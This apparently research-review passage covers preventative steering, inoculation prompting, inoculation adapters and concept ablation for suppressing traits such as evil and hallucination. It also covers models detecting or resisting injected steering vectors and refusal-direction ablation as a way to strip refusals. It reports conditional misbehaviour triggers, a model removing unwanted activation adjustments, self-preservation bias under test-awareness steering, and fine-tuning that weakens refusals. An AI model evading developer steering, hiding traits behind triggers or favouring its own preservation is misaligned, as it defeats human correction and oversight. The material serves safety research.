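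Adding an evil vector during training can produce a less evil model, an effect Anthropic compares to that of a vaccine. Anthropic's explanation is that if the vector already makes the model answer as the training data do, training changes the weights very little, so the trait disappears when the developer removes the vector.

In a follow-up, members of the team tried the method on a more ordinary task, teaching Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended. New facts resemble invented ones to a model, so learning them can also make it more likely to invent facts. Fine-tuning alone raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%. Subtracting the hallucination vector from the finished model, strongly enough to return hallucination to its original level, cut accuracy to 37%. Adding the vector during fine-tuning instead reduced hallucination to the same level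 and left accuracy at 79%.

The team also added the vectors while training on correct medical answers and on answers that the model itself had written, neither of which brings out the traits. Sycophancy and hallucination fell from their starting levels to about zero, evil stayed at zero, and MMLU scores barely changed.

The result with the model's own answers doesn't fit the vaccine explanation very well. Training on those answers requires no change in the model, so the vector can't be supplying a change that the weights would otherwise have to make. It pushes the model away from the data, and training presumably adjusts the weights to offset it. That offset remains after the vector is removed, and the model shows less of the trait than it did originally.

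### What the vector does to the training signal

Grant and colleagues measured this push in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which they fine-tuned on about 4,700 malicious answers. They compared preventative steering with inoculation prompting, which adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts only. Each training example got one of three such requests at random. To compare the methods fairly, they ran extra training with their capital-letters test and chose strengths at which the model learned about half of the habit under either method.

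The table gives an AI judge's scores for evil, from 0 to 100. The third column starts from a model that earlier training had made evil, with a score of 91.7. The last column comes from the extra training and shows the share of letters the model wrote as capitals.

| Defence during training | Evil, starting from the original model | Evil, starting from an evil model | Capitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7 | 91.4 | 99.4% |
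| Inoculation, three prompts | 31.6 | 90.7 | 54.8% |
| Preventative steering, strength 2 | 33.3 | 30.4 | 50.8% |
| Preventative steering, strength 9 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 9.0% |

With preventative steering, the final score depended on the vector's strength and hardly at all on whether the model started out evil. Inoculation prompting barely reduced a trait the model already had. It did slightly better with one fixed prompt and a model whose trait was milder at the start, lowering a score of 34.3 by an average of 8.7 points. Preventative steering lowered the same model's score to 2.1.

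The last column shows the drawback of a strong vector. At strength 9, the model picked up almost none of the evil, but it also picked up almost none of the harmless habit. A single fixed inoculation prompt had the same drawback. Ward and colleagues found a related problem, in that preventative steering left their model worse at number puzzles than GRAFT did.

To find out how the vector protects the model, Grant and colleagues looked at gradients for activations instead of weights. Such a gradient shows how the loss L, the error in predicting the training text, would change if the activation h changed. They compared the direction that reduces the loss with the evil vector v:

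C = cos(−∂L/∂h, v).

C is positive if training pushes the activations towards the trait and negative if it pushes them away. Before training, with no defence, C averaged 0.0122 at the layer where the vector is added. Adding the vector changed C to −0.0214, so the same malicious answers now pushed the model away from evil. Inoculation prompts brought C close to zero, at 0.0023. These values are small because the gradient has thousands of dimensions and the trait direction is only one of them.

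The reversal follows from how the loss responds to the vector. If ε is the strength and the vector goes in at every token position t, then

dL/dε = Σₜ (∂L/∂hₜ)·v.

A weak vector helps the model predict the malicious answers, so the loss falls as the vector's strength ε rises, and the training signal still points towards the trait. Once the vector supplies more of the trait than the data contain, the loss rises with ε and the training signal points away from the trait.

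For the evil trait, the turning point was at a strength of about 0.75, well below the 2 that Grant and colleagues used. At 2, the vector made the training answers harder to predict, raising the average loss from 3.70 to 3.97, while inoculation prompts lowered it to 3.36. Yet protection kept improving well past the turning point, as the final evil score fell from 63.3 at strength 1 to 33.3 at 2 and 2.8 at 9. Anthropic's explanation therefore fits inoculation prompts and weak vectors, but strong vectors seem to work at least partly by training the weights to counteract them.

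The trained models' activations support this. Grant and colleagues measured how far the activations pointed along the evil vector with the vector no longer applied. Compared with the original model, this projection was 5.7 higher after training with no defence and 2.2 higher after inoculation prompting, but 7.0 lower after preventative steering.

### Forcing the gradient by hand

A reversed gradient might accompany the protection without causing it. Grant and colleagues tested this by changing the gradient directly, with no vector in the model. During one pass of training on the malicious answers, they forced the gradient's component along v to point away from evil, and the final score fell from 90.0 to 0.5. Forcing it towards evil during training on harmless answers gave a score of 97.7. The same changes along a random direction had no effect.

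Removing the component altogether left the score at 89.6, so stopping the training signal from pointing towards the trait isn't enough. Removing it during preventative steering raised the score from 23.6 to 43.2, but the vector still gave considerable protection. Removing it during inoculation prompting made no difference. The reversal is therefore one cause of preventative steering's effect, but there must be others. These experiments were also cruder than preventative steering because they changed the gradient at every layer. Forcing the gradient for more than one pass reduced the model's output to nonsense.

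The reversal appeared for six of the seven traits tested on this model and for evil on three other models, but its size didn't predict the strength of the protection. On Llama-3.1-8B, inoculation prompting cut the evil score from 90.9 to 0.9, while preventative steering cut it only to 55.8. Hallucination was the hardest trait for preventative steering to reduce. On Qwen2.5-7B, a vector at strength 9 lowered the hallucination score only from 99.3 to 86.0, even though the gradient had clearly reversed.

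It isn't clear that preventative steering leaves lasting resistance, as a vaccine does. When Grant and colleagues switched off the vector in models that had trained with it, the training data generally pushed towards the trait again, sometimes more strongly than before training. For evil on Qwen3-4B, C without the vector was 0.019 before training and 0.037 after. Judging from the gradient rather than a direct test, a customer who later fine-tuned such a model on similar data without the vector would probably teach it the trait.

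### What general ability tests miss

Anthropic's case for preventative steering over ordinary steering rests largely on MMLU scores. Tang, Murillo and colleagues tested whether the method changes how readily a model refuses harmful requests in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026). They fine-tuned three models on sycophantic or hallucinated answers while adding the corresponding sycophancy or hallucination vector at one layer, at strengths from 0 to 3. Coherence stayed flat or rose slightly, and MMLU scores changed by at most 2.1 percentage points in any series.

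Refusals changed much more. On Qwen2.5-7B, the hallucination vector cut the success rate of harmful requests on one benchmark from 72.3% to 4.4%, while hallucination only fell to 77.3%. The vector may mostly have prevented damage from the fine-tuning, since training on hallucinated answers seems to have weakened the model's refusals. The sycophancy vector had smaller effects, and their direction varied by benchmark. On Llama-3.1-8B, harmful requests succeeded more often on one benchmark (11.9%, up from 8.2%) and less often on another.

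Tang and colleagues ran each setting once, so the small changes could be noise. The large changes show that a vector for one trait can alter quite different behaviour without noticeably changing MMLU scores.

Losing a trait also doesn't give the model the behaviour that should replace it. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* found that models trained with inoculation prompts rarely both rejected a user's false claim and supplied the right answer.

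### Does the model only tie the trait to the vector?

A less reassuring explanation is that the model might learn the trait in full but show it only when the vector is on, much as a model can learn to speak French only when prompted in French. The finished model would then seem free of the trait only because it was tested with the vector off.

The vector seems to do more than mark the training context, because any vector could do that, and the two others tested gave little protection. When Grant and colleagues used a random vector of the same length as the evil one, the model kept 98% of the evil it would have learned without a defence. With a sycophancy vector, it kept 95%. Random and neutral prompts, used as inoculation prompts, were about as ineffective, leaving 97% and 95%.

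These controls rule out the possibility that the vector serves only as an arbitrary marker. They don't rule out a more specific association, because a vector that already produces evil might be much easier for the model to associate with evil data than a random one.

Changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, did affect the models' evil scores. Grant and colleagues trained and tested their models with the instruction "You are an LLM chatbot." When they tested with Qwen's default system prompt instead, the score fell from 33.3 to 4.8 after preventative steering and from 31.6 to 1.2 after inoculation prompting. The model trained without a defence lost only 6.7 points. So most of the evil behaviour that got past the defences appeared only with the training prompt, and a developer who tested with a different one would have missed it.

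### The argument over inoculation prompting

Researchers have debated this kind of conditioning mostly in connection with prompts. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on answers that were always in Spanish and in capitals, adding the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." Without the instruction, the trained model answered in English but still in capitals, so it seemed to have learned only the capitalization.

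Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, argue that part of this effect comes from the difference between the training and test prompts. A model trained with a fixed prompt may learn to show all the behaviors in the training data mainly when that prompt is present. They call this conditionalization and looked for it in seven experimental setups, most of them replications of earlier work.

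In one setup, the training answers were both French and playful, and the researchers wanted to keep the French and suppress the playfulness. A fixed inoculation prompt suppressed both. Irrelevant prompts, such as a fact about bismuth, also suppressed some of the traits. Replacing the fixed prompt with thousands of rephrased versions brought back most of the French and only a little of the playfulness, but in most other setups rephrasing also brought back the unwanted trait. Irrelevant prompts didn't always suppress traits, and in the Spanish and capitals setup they helped the traits generalise. Riché and Warncke conclude that conditionalization explains some of the published results, but they can't say how much. They ran each setting only once.

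Grant and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether inoculation prompts suppress only what they describe. Neutral prompts and random facts left at least 92% of the evil trait in place under every training recipe they tried, so irrelevant prompts don't protect against it. But when the training answers were both evil and in capitals, an inoculation prompt that asked only for capitals cut the evil to 18% of its usual level. With Tan, Woodruff and colleagues' training recipe, the same kind of prompt left 79%. How selective the method looks therefore depends heavily on the details of training.

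*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that, in models with 6.9 billion parameters, inoculation still gave some protection when the inoculation prompt was present during testing. If inoculation only tied misbehaviour to the prompt, the misbehaviour should have returned in full. Prompts that asked for misbehaviour also protected better than placebo prompts.

In an online discussion of *Inoculation prompting*, a member of another early project on the method suggested that the prompt makes the model behave worse than the training data, so the data no longer push it towards misbehaviour. This resembles the mechanism for strong vectors, but the loss measurements don't support a complete parallel, because inoculation prompts made the malicious answers easier to predict and strong vectors made them harder.

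### Triggers that developers don't expect

If some conditioning remains, a user could bring the trait back by accident. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied this with emergent misalignment. This occurs when training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave in unrelated conversations. Inoculation prompts removed the problem on standard tests, but the models misbehaved again when the system prompt resembled the inoculation prompt, even when the system prompt meant the opposite. The effect was weaker but still present when the training answers came from the model itself or included its reasoning.

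A model can learn conditional behaviour without a control interface. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversations. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions, but to 22.3% when the system prompt asked for the answer in a code template. Models seem to learn both a behaviour and when it applies, and an inoculation prompt gives them one more cue to use.

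Making the cue more specific hasn't solved the problem. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented token as part of the inoculation, but prompts without the token could still trigger the misbehaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Prompts that recovered more of the suppressed behaviour produced activations closer to those produced by the inoculation prompt.

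Users can't add a persona vector by typing, but Anthropic found that prompts encouraging a trait move the model's activations along that trait's vector. Such a prompt might partly replace the missing vector.

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, trained a LoRA adapter on examples of the unwanted trait, froze it, and attached it while a second adapter learned the task. They then discarded the first adapter and kept the second. They found no new triggers with this method in three setups where inoculation prompts had created unexpected ones. An automated search for harmful prompts also found none beyond those that already worked on the original model, though the researchers call this weak evidence. The protection depended on what the first adapter had learned. A random adapter of the same size gave none, and one trained on an unrelated trait gave only some.

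Two variants added gates that learned, along with the task adapter, how strongly to apply the frozen adapter to each input. One variant also gated the task adapter. The gated versions kept more of the wanted behaviour but also left more triggers, and the one that gated both adapters left the most. Letting the parts adapt to each other may therefore have made the trait more dependent on context.

The study also compared these methods with preventative steering in nine setups covering five model families. On average, the simple adapter suppressed the unwanted trait more strongly, while preventative steering kept more of the wanted one. The uncertainty was too large to say how much better the adapters were overall. An adapter is also far larger than a vector and needs its own training run, so the comparison doesn't match size or compute. Vectors and adapters clearly outperformed prompts when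 the model refused to show the trait on request or couldn't yet do so. In three such setups, the adapters worked every time, preventative steering worked twice, and inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods.

### Removing the direction instead of adding to it

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) instead removes the unwanted concept's direction from the activations during training, as Fraser and Wielopolski did to suppress red, and restores normal operation afterwards. It also removes the gradient's component along this direction. During training, later layers receive no variation along the direction, so training cannot improve the model's predictions by using it.

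Setting the activations' component along the evil vector to zero can act like preventative steering, which adds the vector. An ordinary model's activations may point away from evil, making that component negative. Raising it to zero then moves the model towards evil.

CAFT's developers later tested the two parts of the method separately in two models. In one model, removing the component only from the activations worked almost as well as full CAFT. In the other, this did nothing, and removing it only from the gradient recovered most of the benefit. The first result would fit CAFT being a form of preventative steering, but the second can't be explained that way.

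The second result also seems to conflict with Grant and colleagues' finding that removing the gradient along the evil vector barely helps. The choice of direction may explain the difference. CAFT's developers looked for directions that fine-tuning itself changes, by comparing a model's activations before and after. Grant and colleagues used a persona vector, and a model can become evil along other directions.

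In the nine setups that Riché and colleagues compared, CAFT was worse on average than preventative steering or inoculation prompting at suppressing the unwanted trait while keeping the wanted one.

### Putting the vector back

The most direct test of dependence is to restore the vector after training and see whether the model works better with it. Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026) did this in *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, though their goal was better reasoning, not safety. Their vector points from the model's activations on its own answer to its activations on a reference answer. They add it at every answer token during fine-tuning and leave it out afterwards.

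On school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 62.8% over three runs with this method and 58.8% with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. The vector's direction mattered here as well. Replacing the vector with random noise gave 54.8% in a single run, and reversing its sign gave 54.6%.

Chen and colleagues then put the vector back into the trained model, which made the model less accurate. This counts against strong dependence, since a model that relied on the vector should have done better with it. However, the test is not ideal, because it used one average vector, while the best version of the method used a separate vector for each training question, computed from the reference answer. The average vector was also harmful in itself, cutting the accuracy of an ordinary fine-tuned model from 59.1% to 44.4%.

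Chen and colleagues checked whether the model had learned to cancel the vector. The LoRA adapter had almost no component along the vector, and its size was within about 1% of that of an adapter from ordinary training. Training with the vector also moved the activations almost perpendicular to it, while ordinary training moved them partly along it. They conclude that the vector supplied the style and format of the reference answers, leaving the weights to learn the rest.

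They also tried to reduce the model's dependence on the vector by steadily lowering its strength to zero during training. In the only run, accuracy was 58.1%, slightly below ordinary fine-tuning, so gradually removing the vector didn't help in this case.

In Grant and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the activations ended up pointing away from the vector. The strength of the vector may explain the difference. Chen and colleagues' vector made the reference answers easier to predict in eight of the ten settings they checked, so training put little pressure on the weights to counteract it. Grant and colleagues used a vector strength beyond the turning point, where the vector makes the data harder to fit.

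None of these studies reports how well the same vector steers the model after training. Chen and colleagues measured mathematical accuracy with the vector restored, not how well it controlled a behaviour. A test would compare the vector's steerability, the slope that Tan, Chanin and colleagues measured, in models trained with and without it. If training has only added a fixed push in the opposite direction, the slope should stay the same and the vector should work as before from a lower starting point. If later layers have come to respond less to the vector, the slope should shrink. The shift of −7.0 in Grant and colleagues' activations shows that at least some of the adjustment was a push in the opposite direction, but not whether the model's response to the vector also weakened.

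## Does exposure to injected vectors teach a model to resist steering?

A model can respond fully to a vector and still resist it, by starting to write what the vector favours and then correcting itself. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) found a model that did this without being trained to. They call the behaviour endogenous steering resistance because it comes from the model rather than from an added defence.

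### Recovery without training

The researchers asked five Llama and Gemma models 38 everyday questions, such as how to fold a fitted sheet, while steering them towards an unrelated topic. Each steering vector was the direction of a sparse autoencoder feature. They left out abstract features and features that the question would normally activate. For each feature, they looked for the steering strength at which an AI judge gave the model's first attempt at an answer about 30 out of 100.

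In one trial, Llama-3.3-70B had to explain how to calculate probability while a steering vector amplified a feature for body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75. The vector was still on during the second attempt, which included a stray reference to Snell's law, a law of optics.

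The judge counted a new attempt only if the model explicitly restarted, with words such as "Wait, that's not right". The resistance rate is then

(share of replies with more than one attempt) × (share of those in which the last attempt beat the first).

For Llama-3.3-70B, this was 7.4% × 51%, or 3.8%. The four smaller models stayed below 1%. Without steering, no model restarted in any of 7,892 trials, so the vectors caused the restarts. Llama-3.3-70B differs from the other models in more than size, so the comparison doesn't show that larger models resist more.

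In over 96% of trials, even this model didn't visibly recover. The recovery rate may be inflated for Llama-3.3-70B, because the researchers steered it at a layer where recoveries were easier to see. But the metric misses any recovery that the model doesn't mention. McKenzie and colleagues tried a second judge to detect these silent recoveries, but its scores were too high. A human gave an average of 3.3 out of 10 to replies that this judge had rated 8 or more.

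Recoveries were most common at strengths just below the calibrated one. Stronger vectors made the text repetitive, which left the model little chance to correct itself. The effect also occurred at a rate of 3.6% with vectors computed from random Wikipedia article titles, so it doesn't depend on sparse autoencoders.

### Detecting the vector or rereading the text

A model could restart because something in its activations seems wrong, or simply because the text so far doesn't answer the question. To separate these explanations, McKenzie and colleagues copied the beginnings of off-topic replies that Llama-3.3-70B had written under steering, then had the same model continue them with the vector off. It corrected itself in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, depending on how much text they copied. With the vector on throughout, it did so in only 2% to 3% of cases on the same prompts. (This is below the earlier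 7.4% because the test needed long off-topic passages, which ruled out prompts where the model had corrected itself early.)

Off-topic text is therefore enough to cause a restart, and the model doesn't have to detect the vector. The vector also seems to hinder recovery, since about 95% of corrections worked with it off, compared with about half with it on.

It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after a correction, since the vector is still pushing it away. Language models tend to continue in the manner of recent text, so a few on-topic sentences might be enough. The researchers tested this on 447 recoveries by scoring the relevance of steered text in three conditions:

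| What the steered model wrote | Relevance score |
|---|---|
| A reply with no earlier text to build on | 8.7 |
| A continuation of an on-topic passage written without steering | 30.4 |
| Its own text after a correction | 54.5 |

By this measure, recent on-topic text explains about half of the improvement. The unexplained half may be overstated, because a case counted as a recovery only if the correction had worked, while the other continuations were not selected for quality. This selection would produce some of the gap even if the model had no other way of resisting.

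Text written earlier can weaken steering in reasoning models too. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that a vector had much less effect when the model's written reasoning was already fixed than when the model wrote new reasoning under steering.

McKenzie and colleagues also looked for parts of the network that contribute to restarts. They paired questions with the correct answers and with answers to other questions, and found 26 features whose activity differed between the two. Setting these features to zero during steering cut the resistance rate from 3.8% to 2.8%. When they removed random features with similar activity instead, the rate was 4.2%, a change within the margin of error. On 20 new questions, setting the 26 features to zero cut the rate from 5.0% to 3.8%, but that is a drop of only about three recoveries, from 12 to 9.

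The 26 features seem to contribute to restarts, but they don't look like a dedicated error detector. Only about half were clearly more active on off-topic text.

### More attempts, but no better at recovering

A short instruction had a much larger effect than removing features. When the prompt told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, the share of replies with a restart rose from 7.4% to 31.7%, and the resistance rate rose to 14.8%. About half of the restarts helped, as before. A user could therefore weaken the effect of a developer's vector by adding a sentence to the prompt, perhaps without knowing that the vector exists.

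The researchers also had another language model write answers that wandered off topic, admitted the mistake and started again, then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on a mix of these and normal answers. They counted only the correction and what followed towards the loss, so that the model wouldn't learn to wander. They then recalibrated the steering strengths so that first attempts were about equally bad in every version of the model. The model restarted more often when its training data contained more self-correction, but the share of restarts that helped stayed about the same.

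The model seems to have learned to write corrections without getting better at recovering from steering. However, this result comes from a single training recipe, in which the model practised correcting another model's text without any vector injected into its own activations.

### Training models to report a vector

Some models can already detect some injected vectors. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers injected vectors for concepts such as "bread" and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. At one injection strength, Gemma3-27B reported 10.8% of the injections and raised no false alarms. Ablating the direction associated with refusing requests raised the detection rate to 63.8% and the false alarm rate to 7.3%, so the model's usual training seems to suppress part of the ability.

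The ability also comes from ordinary training. In OLMo-3.1-32B, a model with public checkpoints, it first appeared after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Training on the better answers alone didn't produce it.

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) used LoRA to train the ability directly in seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They built difference-in-means vectors for 500 concepts and injected them about two-thirds of the way through the network, at the last token of the prompt. Half of the detection examples contained a concept's vector, and the model had to name the concept. In a quarter, the prompt suggested a different concept from the injected one. An eighth contained a random vector, which the model had to learn to dismiss, and an eighth contained no vector. The researchers also added an equal number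 of ordinary instructions without vectors to preserve the models' other abilities.

The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of the injections on 121 new concepts, up from 7.9% before training, and named the right concept for 71.2%. The weakest, Llama 3 8B, detected 43.3%. None of the models reported a vector when there wasn't one.

*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) shows why such results need controls. In an untrained Llama-3.1-8B, a vector made the answer "Yes" more likely by the same amount whether the question was about injected thoughts or humans breathing underwater. A bias toward "Yes" can't fully explain Fonseca Rivera and Africa's results, because their trained Gemma 2 9B correctly dismissed 94% of random vectors.

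### What the detector responds to

Fonseca Rivera and Africa expected detection to be learnable because a vector moves activations outside their normal range. If Σ describes how the activations normally vary, the strength of the evidence for an injection is

SNR = α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v).

When v has length 1 and the activations vary along it independently, with standard deviation σ, this simplifies to α/σ. A push of 10 stands out if σ is 2, since the ratio is 5. If σ is 20, the ratio is 0.5 and the push is hard to distinguish from the normal variation. The formula predicts that detection rises sharply once the vector is strong enough, and Gemma 2 9B's detection rate fits this prediction. It was zero at strength 0.5, 56% at strength 1 and 94% at strength 2.

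Detection depended on a vector's direction as much as its strength. The researchers computed vectors for the same concepts using other methods, scaled them to the same length, and measured their cosine similarity to the training vectors, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. At similarities of about 0.8 or more, the trained model detected 89% to 96% of the vectors. At 0.7 it detected 64%, and below 0.3 it detected at most 9%.

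The model had therefore learned to recognise a particular family of vectors rather than disturbances in general. The training may have encouraged this, since it rewarded the model for dismissing random vectors. A model trained this way might respond quite differently to a vector computed by another method, even if it represents the same concept.

### Easier to steer after training

Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested whether a model that can detect steering is also better at resisting it, using five of the models and 150 factual questions. For each question, they built a vector to steer the model toward a plausible wrong answer, then counted how often the model gave that answer. They built the vectors separately for the original and trained versions of each model, matched their lengths, and averaged the results over six steering strengths.

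| Model | Injections detected, before and after training | Steered to the wrong answer, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% / 95.5% | 21.2% / 34.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% / 90.8% | 14.1% / 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% / 85.5% | 24.2% / 28.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% / 50.0% | 33.0% / 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% / 43.3% | 33.0% / 42.6% |

All five became easier to steer, by between 4.3 and 25.4 percentage points.

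Part of the reason is that strong vectors had been garbling the original models' replies. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's replies were incoherent. An incoherent reply doesn't contain the chosen wrong answer, so it counts as failed steering and makes the model look resistant. The trained models stayed fluent and often gave the chosen wrong answer.

Suppose a vector produces the wrong answer in half of coherent replies. A model with 55% incoherent replies would give the wrong answer 22.5% of the time, and one that always stays coherent would do so 50% of the time. The second model seems more than twice as easy to steer, although the vector affects coherent replies equally in both. The averages in the table don't reveal how much of the increase arose this way. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) avoids a similar problem by excluding garbled replies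 from its detection rates.

A model that stays fluent while the vector takes effect is tolerating the steering, which is what developers who steer models want. A better test of resistance would count how often the model still gives the correct answer.

Resisting the vectors also would not have helped the models in training. In the toy example from the first section, the model learned to cancel the handle when the target was the same with the handle on or off. Here the targets differed, because the model had to report a concept vector when one was on. Ordinary instructions never came with a vector, so the model never practised answering them correctly in spite of one. Fonseca Rivera and Africa suggest adding such practice, though they don't know whether it would weaken detection.

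Measurements inside Gemma 2 9B fit this account. The vectors for different concepts pointed in different directions when injected, but over the next 13 layers their effects turned towards a shared direction that produces the report. When the researchers skipped those layers and added the expected final effect at the last layer, the model was as likely to report an injection as in a normal steered run. They argue that this signal leads to a report but doesn't feed back to counteract the vector.

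*CounterSteer* (2026) describes a similar gap in prompt injection, where a model wrongly follows instructions contained in text from an outside source. One direction in the activations cleanly separated attacks from other text, but steering along it left the attack success rate unchanged at about 30%. A network can contain information about an intervention without using it to determine its output.

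### Damage from the fine-tuning itself

Training might also have made the models easier to steer by damaging them. Fonseca Rivera and Africa gave Qwen 2.5 32B 100 harmful requests while adding a vector meant to increase compliance. The table shows how many it complied with.

| Vector strength | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1% | 23% |
| 4 | 2% | 34% |
| 8 | 4% | 37% |
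| 16 | 13% | 49% |
| 32 | 19% | 55% |

Training weakened the model's refusals even without steering. The gap between the two versions is 36 points at strength 32, and 22 of those points remain with no vector.

The remaining 14 points mean that the vector works better on the trained model only if the effect is measured in percentage points. On that scale, it moved the trained model by 32 points and the original by 18. But the steerability slope that Tan, Chanin and colleagues use is based on odds, and the vector multiplied the odds of compliance by about 23 in the original model and only about 4 in the trained one. The figure of 23 is rough, because the original model complied with only one request without steering. The researchers also computed the vector from the original model, so it may have suited the trained one less well. These results show clearly that the trained model is less safe,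 but not that it has become more sensitive to steering.

The models' general abilities also declined. Gemma 2 9B's MMLU score fell from 73.9% to 51.1%, and its score on school mathematics problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. The Qwen models declined less. Gemma also had the largest rise in wrong answers under steering, as one would expect if the training had damaged its factual knowledge.

Turning down the LoRA adapter recovered much of the loss. At 70% of full strength, Gemma still detected 77% of injections, and its scores rose to 67.0% on MMLU and 66.5% on mathematics.

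Losses this large aren't inevitable. Hahami and colleagues trained Llama models to say which of ten sentences had received a vector. The smallest model's average accuracy rose from 9.6%, about chance, to 60.6%, while its MMLU score fell only from 49.1% to 46.7%. The 8B model lost 1.9 points on MMLU, but its accuracy rose only from 16.8% to 28.3%.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa compared each trained model with its original, so their results combine the effects of the vectors and of fine-tuning in general. Separating the two would require a third version of each model, trained for the same length of time on similar data but without any vectors.

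### What this means for safety tests

A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested, so some safety tests rely on steering. Researchers can try to suppress this recognition with a vector and see whether the model's behaviour gets worse. According to Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Anthropic has used this kind of intervention on a commercial model.

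A model that detects an injected vector could infer that it is being tested, which would defeat the purpose of using the vector to suppress test awareness. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), suppressing test awareness in Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B barely changed how often the model favoured its own preservation. The study presents this as evidence that the model wasn't hiding such a bias during tests. But the same result could occur if the vector failed to remove the awareness, or if the model recognised the intervention.

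Steering in the opposite direction, towards more awareness, lowered the self-preservation rate from 56.7% to 39.9%. The vector therefore does affect the behaviour, so a simple failure is less likely. However, the vector needn't work equally well in both directions.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) included the usual random-vector control when steering Llama-3.1-8B along a direction that separates tests from real use. The main vector raised the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, and the random one didn't. This rules out general disturbance as the cause, but the model could still have been responding to detecting the main vector. Fonseca Rivera and Africa's models reported meaningful vectors but not random ones, so a random-vector control wouldn't expose a model that changes its behavior whenever it detects a meaningful vector.

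There is little sign so far that models use detection to resist steering. The detection studies mostly tell the model about injections and ask whether it notices one. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that the model detected fewer injections and raised more false alarms when asked only whether it noticed anything unusual. Evaluators still have good reason to check whether a model can report the vector they inject, and to avoid relying on steering alone. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), stating in the prompt that a scenario wasn't a test changed the model's behaviour more effectively than vectors did.

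### Resisting the developer as well

Resistance to steering would protect a model against an adversary who can change its activations. But McKenzie and colleagues point out that a model can't distinguish a harmful intervention from a beneficial one, so the same resistance could undo a developer's safety steering.

The experiments didn't cover safety steering, and their results may not carry over to it. They excluded abstract features because models have trouble recognising abstract steering as abnormal. Honesty and caution are also abstract, and a vector for either won't necessarily take an answer off topic, so the model might have nothing obvious to correct.

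A model may respond to a vector's effects even without knowing where the vector came from. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, gave OLMo-2-32B a tool that removed an unexplained "adjustment" to its activations. When the adjustment was a vector built from descriptions of distress, frustration and similar states, the model removed it on about 35% of turns, compared with about 7% for random vectors and 4% to 5% for vectors for positive states. A developer's correction that resembled a negative state might therefore meet more resistance than other corrections, at least in a model that could remove it.

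Developers already consider steering for controls that users might not want. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it limited the model's help with developing advanced language models without telling users when the limits applied. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* quotes Anthropic naming steering vectors among the possible methods. Fortune (2026) reported that the restriction would have affected about 0.03% of traffic. After criticism, Anthropic made the safeguard visible and now passes such requests to another model. If the hidden safeguard used steering vectors, a model trained to resist them might have undone it, and one trained to report them might have revealed it to users.

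In principle, a model could be trained to resist selectively, keeping its behaviour unchanged under harmful vectors and changing it as intended under the developer's. This is hardest when both use the same direction, as when an adversary subtracts a refusal vector and a developer adds it. A model that had stopped responding to that direction, as in the toy example, would be unaffected by either. A real network could learn to cancel only the subtraction, but its training would have to include both subtraction and addition, with a different target for each.

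## Do circuit breakers and training under ablation make safety behaviour harder to remove?

Resistance to steering would be especially useful for refusals. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that chat models' refusal of harmful requests depends largely on a single direction in the residual stream, which they estimated as the difference between the mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. If r is the unit vector in this direction, ablating it changes the activation h at every layer to h − (h·r)r, the same operation that Fraser and Wielopolski used to suppress red. When Coalson and Hong (2026) did this to Llama-3-8B in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose from 2.5% to 92%. Anyone with a model's weights can make the change permanent, so developers who publish their weights have good reason to want refusal to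 survive it.

Some defences train directly on the model's internal states. Others remove the refusal direction during training, so that the model has to learn to refuse without it.

### From steering representations to training on them

Representation engineering began with reading and steering a model's activations, and researchers later trained models with losses computed on those activations. Ordinary training compares the model's text with the desired text, while a loss on activations can change how the model represents something without specifying what it should write. RMU, the unlearning method that Shilov and colleagues tested, uses such a loss to push the activations on hazardous text towards a random vector.

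Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, developed this idea into a defence for chat models. They start with two copies of a model, freeze one and add LoRA adapters to the other. Training adjusts the adapters so that the second copy's activations on harmful text stop resembling the frozen copy's, while its activations on ordinary text stay the same. Each goal has its own loss:

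L_break = max(0, cos(h_frozen, h_adapted)) on harmful text

L_keep = ‖h_frozen − h_adapted‖ on ordinary text

The copies start out identical, so the cosine starts at 1. Training lowers it towards 0, where the two activations are perpendicular. The maximum removes any incentive to go further and make them point in opposite directions. At step t of T, the total loss is

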